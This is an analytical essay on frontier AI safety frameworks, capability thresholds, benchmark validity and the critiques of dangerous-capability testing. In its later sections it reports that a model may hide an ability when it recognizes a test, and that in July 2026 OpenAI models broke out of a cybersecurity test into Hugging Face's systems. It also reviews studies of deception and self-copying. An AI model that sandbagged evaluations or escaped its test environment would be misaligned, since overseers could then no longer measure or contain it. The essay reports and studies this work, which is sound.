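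OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. It rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act without human help. OpenAI planned to test each model both with its safeguards on and without them, after training the version without safeguards for the harmful task. The score without safeguards determined how well the company had to protect the weights, and the score with safeguards determined whether it could release the model. The tests were to be repeated at least every time effective compute doubled. OpenAI also committed to act on forecasts. In one hypothetical scenario, staff predict that a model still in training will reach critical cyber risk within six months, and the company halts training until it has adequate safeguards.

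Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, set thresholds called Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Google DeepMind planned to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and to set its "early warning" tests six times below the danger level, so the buffer only just covered the gap between tests. The framework listed several grades of security and deployment safeguards but didn't yet specify which ones each threshold required. One critic titled a review *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

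The table shows only the first version of each policy. Anthropic, for example, completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, according to a copy of its update page on the Longterm Wiki.

| First version | If | Then | Pause clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Tests suggest that a model is close to the next safety level | For ASL-3: weights that non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal, and a release that withstands expert red-teaming | Stop training, or delay release, until the required protections are ready |
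| OpenAI, December 2023 | A model reaches "high" or "critical" risk in any category, or the company forecasts that it will | Tighter security, and safeguards that reduce the remaining risk | No release above "medium"; no further development above "high", except to improve safety |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A model passes the early warning tests for a Critical Capability Level | A response plan that the company draws up case by case | Put development or release on hold, or take other steps such as writing more precise tests |

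The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) extended the approach to sixteen companies on May 21, 2024. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, they included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it would, "in the extreme", not develop or release the model at all. The companies could base thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, and could change their approach if they publicly explained why. Painter put the number of signatories at up to 20 by February 2025.

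### Who sets the threshold

Each company chose the thresholds in its own framework, and a company that profits from releasing models has a reason to set them high. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who welcomed OpenAI's framework, wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that its critical thresholds seemed too high and that the framework relied on OpenAI honoring its spirit. Karnofsky notes that the companies explained little about how they chose their thresholds. He also thinks the public should have a say, because which potential catastrophes justify costly safeguards depends partly on values.

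The Seoul pledges call for input from "trusted actors", including the companies' home governments "as appropriate". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own. In the meantime, the companies made the decisions themselves. Anthropic could change its policy only with approval from its board, which first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person they named made the decisions, and the board could reverse them.

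Vague wording gives a company further discretion. To reach OpenAI's "high" level for biology, for example, a model had to give "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve companies' frameworks, found that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best current practice on every point would have scored 54 percent, three times the median score.

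Karnofsky replied to this kind of criticism in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024). He argued that risk management as rigorous as that used in nuclear power could take decades to develop for AI, and that the realistic alternative to a rough framework was to have nothing in the meantime. Companies release imperfect products and improve them, and he argued that they could treat their safety policies the same way. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they have listed as open. This approach is reasonable for a new field, but it also leaves companies free to weaken their frameworks, so outsiders need to be able to tell whether a revision is an improvement.

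### Why a promise would hold under competition

A company that pauses falls behind any competitor that doesn't. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and called for regulation and probably international coordination in the long run. When companies signed the Seoul pledges, there was already some reason to doubt such commitments. Four major developers had agreed at the previous summit to let government testers examine models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of them had yet to do so.

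METR recommended an escape clause for this problem. A company could continue if it had strong reason to think others were going ahead with comparably dangerous models and it had tried everything else. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities openly that its work was no longer safe, and press for government action that would bind every developer. Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. It also said that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse Anthropic's own, and that Anthropic would not count rival AI models among attackers' existing resources when judging how much a model added to the risk.

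An escape clause makes a commitment easier to make, but it also releases the company when competition is closest, which is when the commitment matters most. Painter thought developers would very likely feel pressure to break their own limits because others were breaking theirs, and he mainly wanted them to admit it. If several companies said publicly that they could no longer manage the risk, and had already written down the rules they wished everyone would follow, a government would know what to enforce.

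Even a promise that a company might not keep can change what it does beforehand. According to Painter, managers tend to see safety and security teams as less important than the teams that build new products. Once a policy makes the next model's release depend on safety and security teams, managers can see that neglecting them could delay it, and Painter had seen companies respond by putting more money and staff into the work. The burden is much greater for small companies. One person told him that meeting the security requirements might take all 30 of a start-up's staff away from research.

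### Whether the rule acts too late

In 2024, many critics of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, called for "evidence-based" policy. They argued that lawmakers should wait until they knew more, since nobody had yet seen a model help an amateur make a biological weapon. But as the newsletter Transformer pointed out, a prominent paper on evidence-based policy also called for a "blueprint" that would match conditions, such as specific model capabilities, to policy responses. This is close to an if-then commitment, so a skeptic who accepts the blueprint has little reason to reject if-then commitments in principle, though they may still dispute a particular threshold.

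Waiting for evidence of a capability can be too slow, though it is safer than waiting for a disaster. Transformer warned that a law may come too late if legislators start work only after a model crosses a threshold and then take 24 months. It favored immediately requiring companies to write commitments and keep them, as SB 1047 would have done, while leaving the details to the companies until the science improved. Some later laws adopted parts of this approach.

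Safeguards take time to build as well. In 2024 nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without also refusing many harmless ones. Buffers and forecasts give a company some warning, but if the safeguards don't exist when the warning comes, the commitment requires the company to stop. Karnofsky conceded that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be mature enough to contain them. He also thought that people who see the danger as huge and imminent would probably never find the framework cautious enough.

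Whether that objection is fatal depends partly on how much warning there will be. Paul Christiano, who helped METR develop the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that there would probably be stronger signs of dangerous capabilities before anything catastrophic happened. He thought a very good policy, implemented effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. A commenter called that figure "wild", because much of the uncertainty about how AI will turn out comes from not knowing how hard the underlying problem is. If it is very hard, companies could see the warning signs in time and still not know how to make their models safe.

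The warning also has to come from a test that models can still fail, and by early 2025 Painter was finding such tests harder to make. METR had spent months building AI research tasks meant to take human experts eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. He expected that companies would soon have to show that their safeguards worked, rather than that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. He feared that they would make this change too slowly, and would keep making half-hearted arguments that their models were incapable after the models had crossed the thresholds.

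## The objection that the tests do not show what is claimed

An if-then commitment works only if evaluators can tell whether a model has the capability in question, and some researchers doubt that they can. People who study measurement doubt that a high score shows danger, since a model might do well on a virology quiz and still be little use to someone trying to grow a virus. Evaluators may also fail to draw out everything the model can do, so people who worry about catastrophe doubt that a low score shows safety. Both doubts can be right, and answering one does little to answer the other. For example, a harder test makes a high score more worrying but a low score less reassuring, because it gives a dangerous model more ways to fail.

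Whether the tests measure the right thing has legal consequences. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to judge with suitable tools, including benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that this leaves technical experts to decide what counts as "high impact capabilities". Developers of models that pose systemic risk have extra obligations, so if a test measures the wrong thing, those obligations could fall on the wrong companies.

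### A review of 445 benchmarks

Construct validity is an idea from psychology, where researchers wanted to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the makers of AI benchmarks had dealt with the same difficulty. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its questions came from, how its makers scored the answers and what those makers claimed about the results.

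Most of the papers (78 percent) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions concerned something experts disagree about, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so in the rest a reported lead of one model over another could be due to chance. Only 53 percent gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

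These weaknesses can raise or lower a score. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), describes a model that solves a logic puzzle but loses the marks because it didn't present the answer in a complicated format. It also describes people crediting a model with a doctor's expertise because it passed a medical exam, though passing exams is a small part of what doctors do.

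The review's percentages don't automatically apply to dangerous-capability tests. Bean and colleagues warn that they may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and many dangerous-capability tests were released that way. Vague definition is probably a less common fault in these tests. Whether a model can find the mistake in a virology procedure is a much clearer question than whether it can reason, and the review cites dangerous-capability tests by Mary Phuong and colleagues as an example of clear definition.

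Tests of weapon-making have two more serious faults. They can't use the complete real-world task, and experience can't correct them as it corrects ordinary benchmarks. If a coding benchmark overrates a model, programmers who use the model will soon notice. Evaluators of biological risk have no comparable record of attacks to check their scores against.

One way to investigate a benchmark without such a record is to compare it with other benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concerned safety. Two tests of the same thing should rank the models in roughly the same order, but the rankings from safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks had a different problem. Rankings from knowledge and reasoning tests, for instance, often agreed about as well across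 the two subjects as within each. One widely used test of social bias ranked the models more like a reasoning test than like the other bias tests.

If the same is true in biology, a high score on a test of weapons-related knowledge may mostly show that a model is good at exams. That would seriously weaken the test but not make it worthless, since a model that is good at everything may also be a better tutor. Bean and colleagues think the problems they found can be fixed. In a checklist, they recommend that benchmark makers define the ability precisely, choose representative questions, report uncertainty and explain why success on the test bears on the real world, which is the hardest step for anyone testing for weapons capability.

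### What it would take to show that a model could help a novice

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that validity depends on both the test and the claim people base on its score. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what evaluators measured. For example, a high score on International Math Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can also solve textbook linear algebra problems, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

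The first step in their framework is to identify what the claim is about. It may be about a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the problems in a particular textbook, or about a construct, an abstract quality that people can only infer, such as mathematical reasoning. The next step is to ask whether evaluators measured the thing itself or something else and, if something else, what connects the two.

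The criterion for the claim "this model could help a novice make a weapon" is the number of extra novices who succeed because they have the model. Evaluators instead measure things such as accuracy on virology questions. They then infer that the model has a virologist's expertise, that this would make it a good tutor, and that a good tutor could get a novice all the way to a weapon. Salaudeen and colleagues describe five kinds of validity, each of which exposes a different weakness in this chain of inferences.

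Content validity concerns how much of the relevant task a test covers. To make and use a biological weapon, a novice would have to get the materials, equip a laboratory, grow the agent and release it. Questions about failed experiments cover only part of this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that even the 153-person trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and that participants carried out separate procedures without joining them into one workflow. External validity concerns whether a result would hold in other conditions, such as when someone works alone in a garage.

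The claim is weakest on criterion validity, which requires a score to predict an outcome that people already accept as the standard. Evaluators have no set of past weapon-makers, with and without AI help, to compare the scores against. The nearest substitute is the 153-person trial, which showed a gap between models' benchmark scores and their usefulness to novices.

A test has construct validity if its score reflects only the ability it is meant to measure. A model might answer a laboratory troubleshooting question from memory of a published paper, without being able to diagnose a new problem. Evaluators could check for this by seeing whether scores on the test agree more closely with scores on other troubleshooting tests than with scores on general knowledge tests. "Dangerous" can also mean several things. *FUSE* points out that measuring hazardous knowledge alone overstates the risk from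 a model that refuses to share it, while refusal rates alone understate the risk from a model that rarely answers but gives usable instructions when it does.

Finally, consequential validity is about what happens when people act on the result. A false alarm could deprive legitimate biologists of a useful tool, and a false reassurance could make a dangerous model widely available. Developers may also start training models to do well on the test itself.

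A test that fails to support the full claim may still support a smaller one. A question set with a good human comparison can show that a model answers virology questions more accurately than most virologists. Evaluators need a trial to show that the model substantially helps novices in the laboratory. To show that it would help them make a weapon, evaluators also need evidence about the steps the trial left out. A company may not need to prove the largest claim before it acts. For example, it could promise extra safeguards once its model outperforms expert virologists, whether or not that level of skill would be enough for a novice to succeed.

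### How far a result should move a probability

A test's usefulness depends on how often dangerous models pass it and how often harmless ones do. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, so each model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before testing. If a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is the number of dangerous models that pass divided by the total number that pass. The same method works for models that fail.

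| Invented test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 99 ÷ 819 = 12% | 1 ÷ 181 = 0.6% |
| Hard | 70 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 70 ÷ 115 = 61% | 30 ÷ 885 = 3% |

A model that fails the easy test is very probably harmless, because almost every dangerous model passes it. But most harmless models pass too, so a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 to 12 percent. An announcement that a model has "passed a bioweapons test" of this sort therefore gives the public almost no reason to worry. A pass on the hard test is much more informative, but a failure is less reassuring, because 30 of the 100 dangerous models also fail it.

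This supports the usual reply to the measurement researchers, which is to build harder tests. It also supports keeping the easy ones, which take few resources to run and can clear weak models quickly. A model that passes the easy test and fails the hard one has about a 4 percent chance of being dangerous, if the two results are independent.

Real evaluators don't know these pass rates, because measuring them would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous or harmless, which they don't have. Much of the dispute about validity is in effect about these unknown rates. A critic who thinks the hard test is unrealistic might believe that 30 percent of harmless models could pass it, in which case a pass would raise the chance of danger to only 21 percent. People also disagree about how likely a model is to be dangerous before it is tested. Someone who began at 1 percent would reach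 about 12 percent after a model passed the hard test in the table, and could reasonably still oppose expensive precautions.

### What a low score can rule out

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) raise the opposite objection in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about catastrophic AI. They argue that tests set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one, because evaluators have no principled way of knowing when their elicitation is good enough.

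The main example for this objection comes from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of a common type of memory flaw in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave it better tools and a better way of working, without changing the model itself. With these, it exploited 71 percent of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

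Suppose that, in the invented example, poor elicitation makes a third of the models that should pass the easy test fail it. Then 34 dangerous models and 420 harmless ones fail, so a model that fails has a 7.5 percent chance of being dangerous, instead of 0.6 percent. Failing the test now gives almost no reassurance. A model that passes is still as likely to be dangerous as before, because elicitation was equally poor for both kinds of model.

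Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem is growing. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied how the computing power a model is allowed to use on a task affects its score (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They measured computing power in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They allowed 5 million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test for which evaluators usually allow about 64,000. Across seven benchmarks and up to 12 models, they also let models submit answers repeatedly and summarize earlier work when they ran out of room. Larger budgets substantially raised scores in several fields, including cybersecurity. With large budgets, newer models scored higher and solved harder tasks, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss more of what a model can do with each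 generation.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. Scores at high budgets are relevant to what a government could do with the model, and scores at low budgets to what an amateur could afford to do. A single score is hard to interpret without details such as the budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further and treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim about one test set-up.

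Barnett and Thiergart think a test that finds no dangerous capability can still be useful evidence. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to be better than likely attackers at finding dangerous uses, and they can use helpful-only versions of the model and extra training, while the public gets only the finished product. A skilled team could plausibly outperform an amateur, though perhaps not a government. The advantage disappears if the company publishes the weights or somebody steals them. They also thought that evaluations in 2024 were very likely missing important threats or failing to draw out models' full abilities, so evaluators could meet this standard in principle but had not yet done so.

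Evaluators have no such advantage when a model acts on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human managed to draw out. If a model recognizes a test and hides an ability, extra training can bring the ability out only where people have examples of the right answers, so it can't reveal skills that no human has.

Barnett and Thiergart are just as doubtful about using current tests to predict what future models will be able to do. The buffers in company frameworks work only if a milder ability appears well before the dangerous one, but nobody has shown that abilities must appear in that order. A single improvement in training or tools could produce both abilities at once, leaving no time to respond.

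*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring developers to state and justify their assumptions. A developer that relies on a low score would have to publish its reasons for believing that it had considered every relevant threat, that no model could do the dangerous task without also being able to do the test task, and that its elicitation was good enough. Predictions about future models would require seven further assumptions, including that the warning signs will come early enough. Outside experts would review the developer's reasons, and development would stop if the experts found them inadequate.

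Asking developers to state their assumptions is a modest request, and Goemans and colleagues already ask for something similar in their safety-case template. Asking them to stop development whenever their reasons for those assumptions are inadequate is a much larger one, because Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions. Applied strictly, the rule might halt most work on advanced models. People who think the danger is imminent will think that result is correct, but people who think it is remote will object that no one could ever meet the standard.

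### What company reports left unexplained

Companies have drawn firm conclusions from their tests without explaining much. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, found that the test reports OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. For example, OpenAI's o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI still judged that the model was only close to being able to give novices meaningful help, and did not say what result would have changed that judgment.

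Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without giving human scores for comparison. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have crossed its biological threshold and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had not, but it mostly didn't explain what the cut-offs on its tests meant. Stein-Perlman found Google DeepMind's cybersecurity result more convincing, because the scores were low enough to suggest that the company's conclusion was right, even though it didn't say where the threshold lay.

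He also found signs of weak elicitation. Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from one of its models on a set of AI research tasks, while METR had already got 0.51 from the previous version. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

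Readers couldn't tell whether a company's judgment was sound or just convenient for the company. None of this proves that the models were dangerous. A company can reach the right conclusion and explain it badly, and some of the evidence in biology may be too sensitive to publish.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked reports on the same three companies' models more systematically and came to similar conclusions. It compared the reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, and the companies had a chance to dispute the findings. No report gave an example question from a test, a full account of the elicitation, or a specific result that would have proved its conclusion wrong. Each report had strengths that others lacked. On a virology test, for example, only Google DeepMind gave margins of error, but it left out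 the experts' scores, which the other two companies included.

OpenAI's reported results on a virology test hid an improvement between models. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent. When the test's makers later used their recommended version, in which a model must find all the correct options, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. The easier version had probably become saturated. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but the test's makers had not yet published their recommendation, and a reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

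The STREAM standard is a reply to this kind of criticism. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a three-page template. Reed and colleagues, who all worked on the standard, think companies could improve quickly by copying one another's best practices. Where details are too dangerous to publish, a third party can confirm that they exist. A complete report lets other people notice that a test is weak, though it doesn't make the test stronger.

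Weak inferences were still appearing in late 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, with help from either the company's new model, Beam, or a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, Reflection decided it could conclude only that neither model gave novices material help. But those flaws are a reason to doubt any conclusion, including that one. Comparing two AI models also can't show by itself how much either adds to an ordinary web search. Reflection did acknowledge that the trial did not measure laboratory skill, treated it as one piece of evidence among several, and had begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

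### What outside evaluators can check

Independent testing is the obvious remedy when a company evaluates its own models, but its reliability depends on how much access the testers have. Charnock and colleagues found that limits on access can lead evaluators to either underestimate or overestimate a model's danger. Evaluators who can test only the public version may mistake its safeguards for a lack of ability. If they can send only a limited number of questions, they may get too few results to draw a statistically sound conclusion. With too little time, they may also fail to rerun a surprising success and so overestimate the danger.

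Better access for evaluators would help with several faults in company reports. Evaluators who could see a company's internal results and methods could look for badly chosen thresholds and gaps in its tests. Their measurements would be less noisy if they could see the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. They would also need lasting access to the same version of a model, because nobody can repeat a test on a version the company has withdrawn.

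The European Union's code of practice calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the level of access to the release. Minor updates might need only black-box access and minimal information about the model. A large jump in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results, might justify white-box access and comprehensive information, although this would take more of the company's staff time. Outside evaluators would still face the same scientific problems as the company, and they couldn't learn from full access to a model how a novice working in a garage would fare.

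### Acting on weak evidence

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework from *Measurement to Meaning* to 19 studies of whether AI systems have properties that could let them escape human control, such as strategic deception or the ability to copy themselves. Three raters judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered enough of it, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. No study got the top rating on the last question. Only two studies examined self-copying, and their results conflicted.

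Overall, Uuk and colleagues called loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025. The most striking findings were probably overrepresented, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

Researchers may be unable to get better evidence about the most dangerous abilities responsibly, so a low evidence grade might reflect the limits of safe research as much as the absence of danger. Uuk and colleagues conclude that weak evidence of a possibly irreversible harm justifies sustained investment in better tests and monitoring. They advise against dismissal and short-term alarm, and don't want regulators to take resources away from risks with better evidence.

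Barnett and Thiergart also want regulators to expect less evidence for risks with complicated causes, which is harder to accept. This would keep officials from ignoring a danger merely because it is hard to study. But if officials demand the least proof for the harms that are hardest to test, critics can fairly complain that no result could ever count against a precaution. The argument from uncertainty works well for inexpensive measures such as reporting incidents and funding independent tests. It is much less persuasive as a reason to stop developing a model, which Barnett and Thiergart would require of a developer that couldn't justify its assumptions.

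## The objection that the tests narrow the picture of harm

A virology test that measured exactly how much a model could help a novice would still cover only a harm that somebody had chosen to test. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to work at OpenAI, and Sarah Myers West criticize that choice. Both are at the AI Now Institute, a research group known for its criticism of the technology industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI developers borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering but left out its central step, in which a society decides how much risk it will accept.

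They and other critics make four claims, which need different evidence. The first is that testing a model by itself misses harm that comes from how people use it. The second is that the tests leave out discrimination, surveillance, job losses and unreliability because these have no threshold. The third is that companies that write the tests get to define safety. The fourth is that attention to catastrophe leaves less attention for harm happening now.

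### How nuclear engineers set a threshold

Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later in commercial nuclear power, and who pioneered the mathematical analysis of risk. Starr separated the job of technical experts, who estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, from that of the public, which decides through its representatives and regulators how much of that risk to tolerate. He considered it a sign of autocracy when a society's experts also decide how much risk to tolerate.

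Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to the level people accept in everyday life, about one death a year for every 10,000 people. The proposed design target was at least a thousand times stricter.

Engineers can turn a tolerated risk into a requirement for a piece of equipment. For example, if pressure in a chemical plant would rise dangerously once a year without a shut-off system, and the public will accept one explosion every 5,000 years, the system may fail only once in every 5,000 times it is needed. Engineers grade such systems on a scale of four "safety integrity levels". This one would need to meet level 3, which covers failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The safety case comes last and presents the evidence that the system meets its target where people will use it.

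### What AI developers put in its place

The companies' frameworks start from a capability instead. Nobody has settled how many deaths from AI a society would accept, so nobody can calculate how often a filter on dangerous questions may fail. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that Google DeepMind's framework used a safety case to help set the target for its safeguards, whereas in engineering a safety case shows that a system meets a target somebody has already set. They also object that AI companies promise to prevent a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one, which is unfair to Anthropic because its 2023 policy did define the scale of harm it covered. But Anthropic did not state an acceptable probability of that harm either, and nobody can derive an acceptable failure rate without one.

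The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In cybersecurity it is a staged attack to test whether an organization can detect and respond to a real one. In AI it usually means looking for harmful answers, which the company then trains the model not to give.

AI developers could not simply copy the engineers' method. Engineers can measure how often a shut-off valve fails, but an attacker who finds wording that gets past a filter will use it again, so a filter that fails on one random request in 5,000 may fail every time for that attacker. This makes it hard to give safeguards against misuse anything like a safety integrity level, but it is a poor excuse for not rating a translation tool, because testers can count the tool's mistakes. It also doesn't affect who should decide how much risk to tolerate, since a legislature could set that limit even if experts could estimate the actual risk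 only roughly.

Khlaaf and Myers West are most worried about military use. An official who hears that a model has a safety case and has been through red-teaming may assume that it meets military standards that use the same terms. High scores on general tests can look like evidence that a model is ready for a mission, and talk of a race with China makes any delay seem dangerous. Military and civilian standards also influence each other, so if armed forces accept unreliable AI, standards could also fall in policing, energy and border control.

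Their closest evidence for this is Task Force Lima, which the US Defense Department set up to work out how to evaluate these models for military use. They report that the task force assessed general capabilities instead of building on established defense procedures, and that it ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also cite reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when identifying targets, although such models are notably less accurate in Arabic.

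These cases show armed forces adopting AI without the testing that Khlaaf and Myers West want, but they do not show that dangerous-capability evaluations were the reason. A model's failure to help with a bioweapon is not evidence about the quality of its Arabic, and no company framework described so far treats it as such. The evaluations could lower standards if people shorten "we found no dangerous capability" to "safe". The wording makes this a real risk, but the paper has little direct evidence that officials have made that mistake.

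### Harm that depends on use

Aviation regulators certify an aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft. They have no safety test for vehicles in general, and Khlaaf and Myers West think one for general-purpose models makes just as little sense. A mistranslation that inconveniences a tourist could kill somebody if it feeds into a targeting system. Errors can also accumulate when one AI system passes its output to another.

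Everyday chatbot use provides plenty of evidence for this claim. The AI Security Institute reports that widely available chatbots have influenced young people toward self-harm. More than a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, according to the institute's trends report. Whether such a conversation does harm depends on things like the user's age and state of mind, and a less capable chatbot could easily do more damage than a more capable one, so a capability threshold is the wrong tool for detecting this harm.

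*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), in which European Commission researchers reviewed about 110 studies, includes two more examples from medicine. In one study, researchers asked clinicians which tasks they wanted AI to do and compared the answers with existing medical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks did not match what clinicians needed, and none covered the tasks they wanted most urgently. In the other, an X-ray model that seemed good at detecting collapsed lungs was actually detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20 percent when researchers removed the images that contained drains. A hospital would mostly want such a model for patients who have not been treated yet, and the test score overstated how well it would work for them.

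The harm a dangerous capability causes also depends on the surroundings. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said that ordinary security engineering would have stopped them well short of Hugging Face's data. If so, the same models would have done less harm in a better-protected test, but they would still have had the ability to break in, which a capability test is supposed to detect.

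So the evidence strongly supports the claim that testing a model alone misses harm that comes from its use. Many people who build the tests, including Shevlane and colleagues, already agree. The obvious remedy is to keep monitoring a model after its release. The European Union's code of practice requires this of companies that sign it, for example by collecting user complaints and giving outside evaluators free access. But monitoring usually finds a harm after somebody has suffered it, so it is a poor substitute for advance tests when the harm is a pandemic.

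### Harms without a threshold

The easiest way to check the claim about missing thresholds is to compare the company frameworks with the *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Commission's code. Companies can choose to follow the code to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies that follow it must always assess four specified risks and are also expected to identify others.

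| Harm | First frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Covered by all three | Always assessed |
| Cyberattack | A category for OpenAI and Google DeepMind; part of catastrophic misuse for Anthropic | Always assessed |
| AI acting outside human control | All three have a threshold for autonomy | Always assessed |
| Mass persuasion or manipulation | OpenAI only | Always assessed |
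| Discrimination, loss of privacy, sexual images of children or of people who did not consent | No threshold | Companies must consider them when listing possible risks |
| Job losses | No threshold | Not named; "economic security" is the nearest example |
| Unreliable performance | No threshold | Named as a possible source of other risks |

The code is clearly broader, but a company can still leave out most of the harms in the lower half of the table. To count as systemic, an additional risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A model doesn't have to be advanced to rank job applicants unfairly, so a company could consider discrimination, decide that it fails the first condition, and do nothing more about it under this part of the code.

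Civil society groups contested this during the drafting. In March 2025, the third draft moved many fundamental-rights risks to an optional list. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the AI Act already recognized some of these risks, including bias and harm to privacy. A joint letter to the Commission, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), made a similar complaint about child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* argued that such harms can result simply from very large numbers of people using a model, however capable it is. The final version tells companies to draw on these examples when they list possible risks but keeps the condition about advanced capabilities.

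The critics are right that the rules that can stop a release mostly don't cover these harms. Developers have still tested for some of them. They were checking models for racial bias before most dangerous-capability evaluations existed, though a bad result did not commit them to anything.

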